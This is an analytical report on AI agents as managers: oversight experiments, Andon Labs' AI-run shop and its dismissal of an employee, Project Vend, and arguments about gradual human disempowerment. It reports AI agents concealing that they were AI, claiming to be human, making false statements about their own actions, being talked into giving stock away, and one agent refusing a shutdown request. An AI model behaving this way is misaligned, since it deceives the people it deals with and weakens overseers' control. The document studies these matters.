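| Managers at companies with AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
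|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The score fell by about 16 per cent. The figure was still 16 per cent after the researchers revised the paper in July 2026, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an article by members of the team, which puts the result at 18 per cent fewer errors found.

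When managers believed an AI employee had written the documents, they didn't become clearly more confident in them or clearly more willing to let such a system make decisions without a person. But this belief weakened the checks that give managers' formal authority any force.

A change in responsibility explains this better than a change in trust. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager in the study, whose company has an agent called Kevin, said that when errors occur people say "Kevin made a mistake". Wiles told HCAMag that managers treat the work as "already not my job".

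The model can represent this as a smaller stake. If a good decision is worth B to the manager instead of 1, she checks with probability B(1 − ae). If her stake shrinks in proportion to the responsibility she accepts, from 51 points to 42, she would check 18 per cent less often, which is close to the fall in error detection. The match may be a coincidence, since catching errors and finding the best option are different tasks.

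Two things weaken the evidence. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers were at companies with AI agents on a chart, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels but not which companies had agents on their charts, and those companies were larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers checked whether company size, being in the technology industry or daily use of AI could account for the pattern, and none reproduced it.

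The finance managers also read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3's work less because six months without a serious problem is a reasonable basis for trust. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers caught about as many of his errors as of the tool's.

The experiment also suggests that a manager's sign-off can miss many errors even under good conditions. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught only 41 per cent of the errors on average, although reviewing was their whole task and they knew that researchers were watching. They had only 20 minutes for up to five documents, but a manager who approves rotas between meetings may have less.

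### Does a second reviewer help?

Wiles describes the extra requests for review as managers "kicking it down the road", but they can also be read more kindly. The researchers rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually right. At companies with AI agents on a chart, managers checked less well under the AI-employee label, but the label also made them better at asking for review when they needed it.

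Help is useful only if the second reviewer reads the document. Aghion and Tirole considered what happens when several bosses share the benefit of a good decision, and found that each may leave the checking to the others. With two equal bosses, each checks with a probability that solves

E = (1 − E)(1 − ae)/2

Having a second manager sign off on a rota can make it less likely that anyone checks it. In the rota example with the weaker software, a single manager checks 60 per cent of the time. Two managers who share the benefit each check 23 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one of them checks is 41 per cent. With the stronger software, adding a second manager lowers that chance from 24 to 20 per cent.

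The result depends on how much effort checking takes. A second reviewer adds protection if a little checking takes almost no effort and any more takes a great deal, because neither reviewer gains much by leaving the easy part to the other. The result also assumes that the managers split a single benefit. A reviewer with her own reasons to find mistakes would behave differently.

### Recruiters with a better AI

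In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the advice, whereas Wiles and colleagues kept the quality of the work fixed. He hired 181 professional recruiters, gave each 44 résumés, and asked them to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. They had to judge maths ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision against a test result.

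Some recruiters worked without AI. The others were randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one (right about 85 per cent of the time) or a weaker one (about 75 per cent), and were told which kind they had.

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the advice more automatically. The equation E = 1 − ae predicts this, and it could be sensible, because the better AI deserved more trust. But their judgements were less accurate than those of recruiters with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua's model allows for this, because accuracy in the model is perfect when the AI is useless and people do all the work, lower when the AI is useful but makes mistakes, and perfect again when the AI never errs. The probability of getting the best rota follows the same U shape.

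The data are less dramatic than the title of the study. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of the interview decisions from the results:

| Recruiters' support | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the weaker AI were ahead by only one percentage point. The difference was clearer on the measure Dell'Acqua had planned in advance, which accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but even there it was only just statistically significant.

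Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment: the recruiters intervened too often, and the firm would have done better to leave the decision to the AI. A recruiter who had followed the good AI every time would have been right in about 85 per cent of cases. To end up at 74 per cent, the recruiters must have rejected correct advice on at least one résumé in ten.

That is persuasive for this task because the recruiters had almost nothing to add, since a résumé contains little evidence of somebody's score in a maths test. An override helps when the person has information that the software lacks, as the managers in Peru may have had about their analysts, but otherwise it makes the decision worse.

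Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in behaviour. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other group that it had performed "well" and made "some". People might react to those words and ignore the difference between 75 and 85 per cent. If so, how much people check could depend as much on a vendor's wording as on the software's quality. That would fit Wiles and colleagues' results, where a job title made a difference that the documents couldn't explain.

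Neither experiment measured how often managers override software in their normal work, with their own staff and over many months. The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that managers often exercise little control over the decisions they sign off, but it can't show how often this happens in hotels, shops or warehouses.

### Managers have always relied on subordinates

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Aghion and Tirole begin with shareholders who have little control over their board, a board that top executives may dominate, and executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Organisations have long worked like this, and a chief executive who checked everything would get little done. If a manager may trust a deputy who has drawn up good rotas for years, it is hard to see why she may not trust software with a better record.

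Much of this is right, and the calculation above supports it. Giving up real authority is often efficient, and most rotas don't need an hour of anyone's attention. Software may also be the safer subordinate in one respect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate sometimes withholds information so that his boss can't overrule him. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that most AI agents today arguably have no such hidden agenda, although they may still act in ways their users don't want.

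A deputy, however, can lose his job over a bad rota that comes to light months later, so he has a reason to take care over every rota, even when nobody is checking. Aghion and Tirole show that pay can have a stronger effect, because a subordinate who earns enough from good outcomes always recommends what his boss would have chosen.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers who worked with Wiles, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and has no performance reviews. A company can still retrain software, change its penalties or cancel the contract, and the vendor has a reason to be careful because it could lose a customer. But someone has to notice a problem first, and that is likely to take longer the less the manager checks.

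Software also advises many managers at once. Suppose 20 shops each have a deputy who draws up the rota, and each deputy has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking the same thing, such as the last bus home. On average, two shops will have the problem. Their staff can compare their shifts with those at the other 18, and head office may notice that two shops are losing people. If all 20 shops use the same software with the same one-in-ten chance, the average is still two, but either no shop has the problem or all of them do. If all of them do, staff and head office have no better-run shop to compare them with.

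The managers could also make the mistake harder to see by relying on one another. Each may assume that someone must have thoroughly checked a system used at 20 shops. According to Wiles's account of AI employees in HCAMag, managers tend to make a similar assumption, that their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad one. If all 20 managers reason this way, the software's reputation rests on approvals they gave without checking.

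Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Aghion and Tirole mention a view gaining ground among legal specialists in the 1990s that a director or parent company should bear more liability when it has fewer activities or agents to watch. Applied to software, this would make a manager less responsible the more systems her company gives her to approve. That seems fair to a manager with 50 rotas to sign on a Monday morning, but it also means that whoever gave her 50 should answer for the ones she didn't read.

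## What has happened when an AI agent was made the manager?

In most workplaces that use scheduling or dispatch software, a person still approves the software's output before it reaches the staff, even if she barely reads it. Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup behind the shop and café mentioned earlier, tried doing without that person. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop run by Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. In August one of the shop's staff lost their job on Luna's recommendation, and newspapers in several countries reported that an AI had fired a human. According to the lab, people played a much larger part in the decision than those reports suggested.

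### How Luna ran the shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line and security cameras. Co-founder Axel Backlund told ABC News that the aim is to see how AI models behave in situations likely to become common (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

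People do the physical work. An Axios reporter met a store lead, Felix Johnson, who greeted customers and restocked shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), the lab promised that "for now" nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

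Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that it offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students for lacking retail experience. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That reason is commercially sound, but applicants would want to know. Whether to work for an AI is one of the few decisions that belong entirely to them, and they can't make it if they aren't told.

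Luna scheduled staff poorly. On the day after opening, it lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It also approved shifts on seven consecutive days for one employee, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. California may require extra pay for that, and Andon Labs would have been liable. Ordinary scheduling software with a hard limit on consecutive workdays could not have produced such a rota.

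Luna also made stranger mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently because of a location menu on Yelp. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna monitored workers and made false statements about its own actions.

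In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline. The employee there couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A shop assistant can normally sell a mug when the manager is out, but here that decision had moved to Luna.

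### Where the money went

Thirteen days after opening, Luna published a cheerful post, *On Running a Real Business*, about growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. Revenue nearly always grows in a shop's first two weeks. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on reporting by TIME, gives the August balance as $61,200, down from $100,000. Some of that difference must be spending on stock and fittings rather than trading loss. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, blamed lenient management and a lack of business intuition.

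The shop doesn't seem to have recovered since. SFGATE visited in September and found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows a tablet on the counter with an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has used up about $10,000 a month since August, slightly more than before.

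Andon Labs says it never expected the shop to make a profit, so it has kept Luna as manager. An owner who needed the income would probably have replaced Luna by now.

### A boss who approves everything

The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna replied "no worries" when people were late, granted days off even when that forced the shop to close, and offered to lend an employee money. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs count covering Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the lab's Stockholm café. The two had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

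One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Ynetnews, citing TIME, reports that other staff described working for an AI as "nauseating" and "disgusting". These views are compatible, since a person can find a job easy and still dislike having an AI as a boss. Luna had hired only about three people by then, so their remarks can't show how workers in general would feel.

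The leniency gave the staff a good deal of authority. The hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas lost the choice of which room to clean next, but an employee at Andon Market could in effect decide when the shop opened, because Luna didn't enforce the hours it had set. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same employee asking to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its answer, and the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" to keep the employee from leaving the shop unattended.

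Luna had plenty of information from cameras and messages, but it rarely used it to make anyone do anything. Workers have little reason to follow an instruction once they have learned that ignoring it has no consequences.

### The dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs published its account on 14 August 2026. TechFeed's summary has the most detail, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the same order of events.

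1. Six days before hiring, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning, and further ones meant dismissal.
2. The handbook dropped out of the information Luna was working from. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass.
3. Somebody at the lab told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
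4. Luna found the rule and proposed a warning.
5. The person from the lab pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning.
6. Luna went through the full record and recommended parting ways. It cited the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
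7. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that it should happen in a conversation.

The accounts differ on some points. TechFeed calls the proposal in step 4 a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News and Ynetnews call it a formal one. The Next Web describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, which seems to conflict with the lab's count of 27 late arrivals and no warnings for them. That count comes from an earlier post, so the warnings may have come after it.

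### Who decided?

The dismissal belongs on the second step of the scale of delegation, where the system only recommends. Luna had more authority over some other matters.

| Decision | What happened | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Luna's choices took effect | Decides unless the lab objects |
| Leave and lateness | Luna approved the leave and mostly ignored the lateness | Decides unless the lab objects |
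| Dismissal | Luna recommended it after two prompts, and the lab carried it out | Recommends |
| Replacement | Luna recommended a candidate, and the lab set a condition that ruled the candidate out | Recommends |

Andon Labs openly acknowledges its part in the firing. "Luna needed a nudge from us", it wrote, in a passage that Pirate Wires quotes. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the lab as calling this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The claim is defensible if "fired" means that Luna wrote the rule and concluded that the employee should be dismissed, but misleading if it suggests that Luna noticed the problem, raised it or made the final decision.

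The lab had much of the real authority over the dismissal, because it took the initiative twice and supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer. A defender of the lab's wording could say that the first prompt only reminded Luna of Luna's own rule, which a manager with a working memory would have applied in the spring. But the lab chose when to give that reminder, and could have given it after the third late arrival or never.

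The lab also asked again after Luna proposed a warning, and stopped asking once Luna proposed dismissal. There was a good reason for the second prompt, because Luna had missed the earlier warnings. As a general practice, though, asking until the answer is yes gives the person who asks a great deal of power. Suppose an agent recommends dismissal 20 per cent of the time when given a certain record, and each answer is independent of the last. A manager who asks up to three times will get the recommendation with probability

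1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

and can then report, truthfully, that the AI recommended it.

When the lab replayed the scenario, not every model answered as Luna had. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs ran it three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for agreeing with its users too readily, recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

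So the choice of model could decide whether somebody kept their job. The Next Web identifies Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, TechFeed names Opus 4.8, and by December the tablet in KQED's photograph read Claude Fable 5.2. A new model may apply the same handbook more strictly, even though the boss's name hasn't changed. Whoever picks the model and the developer that trained it therefore share some of the authority over discipline. Petersson worries about this. He thinks Luna was softer than a human boss would have been, but Barmann reports that he told Inc. developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

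### The candidate nobody could vouch for

Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment and had changed jobs often. Luna counted the job changes as broad experience. In replays, the models recommended hiring this person in all 21 runs. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

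Luna couldn't reach any of the referees. It still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate, as happened in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one reference, none came, and the candidate didn't get the job.

Luna tried to check references, but went ahead with the hiring when it couldn't. The lab had to make the check a condition that could stop the hiring. This turned a soft constraint into a hard one, as discussed earlier, but Luna had never set a penalty for skipping the check that anyone could look up and raise.

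The episode also shows that the lab interferes more than its stated policy suggests. Petersson has said that it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. But people stepped in over hiring an unreliable shop assistant and over putting up with a late one, neither of which was illegal or unethical. Lichtenberg reports that in June, Petersson told Kristin Stoller, an editorial director at Fortune, that AI agents were running businesses without a single human decision-maker. Two months later, that was no longer a good description of Andon Market, and it may never have been.

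Andon Labs states on its Y Combinator profile page that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Human review can indeed give false assurance, as it did when managers missed most of the planted errors in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. It did some good at Andon Market, probably because the reviewers had only a handful of staff to think about and were studying every decision. A regional manager with 50 such shops would have many more staff to think about and would not be studying every decision.

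### A café in Stockholm and a fridge at Anthropic

The lab's Stockholm café has a similar arrangement. Its lead agent advertised for a barista, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. By mid-May 2026, the café had spent most of its budget of more than $21,000 and made about $5,700 in sales, according to Associated Press figures cited by The Hustle.

Mona, the agent in charge, made most of its mistakes when ordering for the kitchen. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Willison reports that the baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers can see. It seems the baristas could not prevent these orders.

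The café also passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, which Lichtenberg counts among the most rigorous in Europe. Passing is some evidence that an agent can keep a small workplace within the rules. But it's weak evidence about who was in charge, because a workplace can be safe and properly run no matter who makes the decisions.

Both businesses grew out of Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025 by putting an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop at Anthropic's office. Tech.co's *Anthropic AI Claude Pretended It Was Human During Experiment* describes the shop as little more than a small fridge. Employees sent requests over Slack, and Claudius could order stock and ask for contract workers to fill the shelves.

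Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. It conceded that discounts for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers, but after dropping the discounts it brought them back within days, according to Tom's Guide's *AI was given a 9-5 job for a month as an experiment*. It also made up a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

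In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model, stock-control tools and customer-tracking software. Revenue rose and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Claudius remained naive about contracts and imposters. Since the model and the tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone. It suggests that better record-keeping could fix some of the failures at Andon Market, such as the lost rota and the forgotten handbook, though gullibility looks harder to fix.

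When an AI agent manages people, anyone who can persuade it to change its mind effectively makes the decision. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an agent running a vending machine, which Andon Labs had helped set up, to give away its entire stock. A later agent, Vendo, did better when Fortune's journalists tested it in 2026, rejecting a forged letter that claimed official approval for an order. It also refused a staff member's request to shut down and hand control to a human.

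That refusal was right only if the person had no authority to give the order. An agent that stands down whenever anyone asks is as easy to take over as one that obeys a forged letter. Fortune's test doesn't show whether Vendo could tell who had that authority.

### Outside the experiments

Well-documented cases of ordinary firms putting an agent in charge of staff are hard to find. Some companies list agents on their organisation charts, but the finance agent in Wiles and colleagues' example supervises nobody. Some firms have handed over single tasks. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a hiring bot at the restaurant chain Chipotle had cut hiring time from 12 days to four. Most reports of agents hiring people for errands also come from experiments like these, where Luna commissioned a mural and Claudius could call in someone to fill a fridge.

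*Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (Gilman, 2025) describes a less visible practice that may matter more, in which managers consult AI on whether to dismiss someone. The August dismissal at the shop looks much the same. A person suspected a problem, asked Claude about it, added some background when the first answer seemed too mild, and acted on the second. The main differences are that Luna had written the rule and that Andon Labs published what happened. When an ordinary manager does this in a chat window, the employee has no way of knowing that an AI was involved.

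Andon Market is a single case, but it shows that agents built on current models can lose a rule they wrote, leave a problem alone until somebody asks about it, and recommend a candidate after the checks have failed. The replays make it less likely that these failures were flukes of one run.

The shop can't show how working for an agent usually affects people, because its few employees have guaranteed pay, know they are part of an experiment and regularly meet journalists. Petersson's view that a human would have acted much sooner is a reasonable guess, since nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager and the same $100,000. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the same incident database, makes a clearer error. Its full title describes the firing as "leading to financial losses", but most of the money was lost while the employee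 still worked there.

The shop also can't show what an agent would do without researchers watching. Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up its platform, so other people may soon find out. Poor results might not deter firms, according to Anthropic's researchers. Perrigo's 2025 TIME article on Project Vend quotes them as saying that an AI manager "won't have to be perfect to be adopted", only competitive with people at a lower cost.

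### Measuring how much an agent leads

A company might also let an agent plan skilled work, such as software research. Its estimate of how much it had delegated would then depend on what it counted.

Suppose an agent plans a project of ten code changes and writes all of them, and a researcher corrects a few lines in nine. A company that measures who led the work could count the whole project as AI-led, while one that measures whether a person contributed would report human involvement in 90 per cent of the changes. Both descriptions would be accurate, so readers couldn't tell from such figures which of two companies had delegated more.

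A company could truthfully say that people supervised the work whether its researchers read every plan and rejected a third of them or approved plans quickly between meetings. Researchers who used to write such plans should be better than most managers at spotting a bad one. How long they keep that advantage would depend partly on whether newcomers still wrote plans.

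## Could the loss of authority spread across an economy and become hard to reverse?

Andon Labs could overrule Luna with a message, and the Las Vegas hotels let housekeepers choose their room order again after a three-year dispute. In both cases, somebody could still change the system and had a reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this ability across whole economies, without any AI system seizing power and without anyone deciding to hand it over. The core of their argument has four steps:

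1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI that can do most of the work reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards institutions that delegate to AI and punishes those that hold back.
4. Human influence therefore shrinks through many small choices, each of which makes sense to whoever makes it.

Losses in the economy, culture and government would also speed one another up. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that this could plausibly lead to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a permanent loss as one in which people lose their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A country could let software write every rota and still be far from such a loss.

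### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The housekeepers' union could bargain because hotels need clean rooms. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar dependence on people throughout society. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and workers spend much of that pay on what companies sell. Governments need taxes, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

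The closest thing to a test is the "rentier state", which funds itself from sources such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states become less responsive to the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may keep serving people after the state comes to need them less. Nobody has seen an economy that needs almost no human work, so the first premise is untested in the form the argument requires.

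History offers evidence against the second premise. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Automation has also created new decisions for people, such as how heavily a scheduling system should penalise short shifts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people and organisations will mostly remain in control, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

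Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones, whereas AI may take the harder ones too. New decisions won't help people keep authority if AI soon makes those as well. At Lyft, software already adjusts the matching weights that engineers used to choose.

Job cuts provide some early data. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and that AI was a primary reason in over half the cases. The cuts fell mainly on customer support, operations and middle management. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the total doesn't show how many of the workers were managers.

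A drop in the number of managers is also ambiguous evidence about whether people are losing authority. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of people and AI agents in firms, suggests that firms might first shrink because each human manager can do more with AI agents. The managers who stayed might have gained authority, although those who lost their jobs would have lost theirs.

### A game between two firms

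Suppose two delivery companies each have people review their software's decisions before they take effect. Review is slow and costs money, so a company that drops it can undercut its rival. The table shows each company's yearly profit in millions of pounds.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| A drops review | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

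If B keeps review, A earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 7 by keeping it. A therefore does better without review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and earn 8 each, although both would prefer the 10 they each earned before.

Liability can remove the incentive to drop review. If a company without review expects to pay more than £2 million a year in damages, it earns less by dropping review, even if its rival keeps it. At £1.5 million, one company drops review and earns £10.5 million, while the other keeps it and earns £7 million, since it would earn only £6.5 million if it dropped review too. These damages are expected payments, so if only one harm in ten leads to a successful claim, the damages awarded must be ten times the harm for the company to face its full cost.

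Customers could have the same effect by paying for review. If review brings in more than £2 million a year in extra profit, it is worth keeping whatever the rival does. This works only if customers can tell real review from a quick signature.

Competing year after year also helps companies keep human review. Suppose each of two companies keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. The first to drop it gains £2 million in the first year and loses £2 million in every later year. Keeping review is worthwhile if a company values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But this works only if each company can see whether the other still reviews decisions, and a rival can keep requiring sign-off while its managers stop reading what they sign, as they may do even without competition.

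Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a similar trap for layoffs. With the illustrative numbers in their model, a company saves £70 by replacing a worker earning £100 with AI, but the worker then spends less and the industry loses £35 in sales. If two firms share the market, the one that made the cut bears £17.50 of that loss. If ten share it, that firm bears only £3.50. More competition therefore pushes automation further above the level the firms would choose together. In the model, each firm decides once how much to automate, and no voluntary agreement to limit automation holds. The remedy that works is a tax on automation equal to the loss that falls on other firms.

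The £12 million in the delivery game is an assumption that won't fit every task. Peru's environmental agency seems to have done worse without its managers' judgement, whereas the recruiters with the good AI would have done better if they had always followed it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. If so, the temptation to drop review will grow.

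Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of checking the result. Firms then gain by using AI without checking it, while other people bear part of the risk. Their proposed remedies include liability for rare but severe harms. This premise still lacks evidence that firms with careful human review have lost business to rivals without it, and Kulveit and colleagues offer none.

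### Handing over judgement willingly

People may also give up decisions because they like the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, appeared to send Claude's draft word for word, and came back for the next one.

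Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

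Users gave these moderate and severe conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They gave lower ratings where they had clearly acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, which they often regretted. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the chatbot, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

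These results somewhat support the idea that people can hand over judgement without pressure from anyone. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because the study looked at individual consumer chats and the problem was concentrated in private life. Two of its four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study isn't an independent check on that paper's argument. Also, not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

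### What makes delegation hard to undo

Suppose a chain of shops lets software write every rota and stops teaching managers how to do it. If a tenth of the managers who can still write one leave each year, fewer than half will remain after seven years (0.9⁷ = 0.48). The shops may run well in the meantime, so head office might not notice the loss until it wants to switch the software off.

Catalini and colleagues call one version of this the "Missing Junior Loop". Beginners develop judgement by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work also stops training the people who would later check the AI. Experienced staff may add to the problem by turning what they know into training data for their replacements. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill before AI has mastered it, because they expect it to.

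A manager who wants to take over from the software also has to know what it has been doing. Manuals may not record what Finland's former dispatchers knew about winter routes, and nobody at DiDi can simply look up the trade-offs its matching model has learned. If an outside vendor holds the records and the only working version of the system, the customer may have to accept a higher price or a change of model because leaving would cost more.

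Some decisions have become too numerous for people to make. If a city has 100,000 rides a day and a dispatcher can match 30 an hour, replacing the software would take more than 400 dispatchers working eight-hour shifts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace, companies need more AI to keep up. Companies could use a second AI to check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots and create false confidence.

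Such costs make the delivery companies' trap harder to escape. Suppose both have dropped review, and rebuilding it would cost each of them £2 million a year for three years. A company that restored review alone would earn £5 million a year during that time (£7 million minus the £2 million rebuilding cost), compared with £8 million if it did nothing. Expected liability of just over £2 million a year would have been enough to keep review in place, but it would have to exceed £3 million a year to bring review back.

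Little is known about how large these costs are in practice, because Catalini and colleagues' work is theoretical and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues its case without measuring skill loss. The Las Vegas hotels could easily return a decision to housekeepers because the housekeepers still knew how to plan a morning's rooms. DiDi's backup matching engine protects the company if the new model fails, but does not put people back in charge.

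### Who would end up with the power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of the argument about ordinary workers but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, income goes to the people who own the capital. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax AI systems' income. Davidson instead expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world that has solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

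*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that head offices have left decisions to local managers partly because only those managers had the necessary knowledge. AI can record that knowledge and help head offices process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. In *Organizing Intelligence*, however, firms shrink at first, so economists don't yet agree on how AI will affect firm size. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account, the authority that local managers lose still goes to other people.

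Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something, or formally being in charge of it, doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A company's owner could lose control in a similar way. She has the right to switch off her scheduling system, but she can hardly use that right if her shops can't open without the system.

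Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly to avoid the same fate. In both examples, authority also moved from some people to others, from kings to parliaments and from aristocrats to industrialists. These cases show that people can keep formal ownership while losing real power, but they don't show that authority can leave people altogether.

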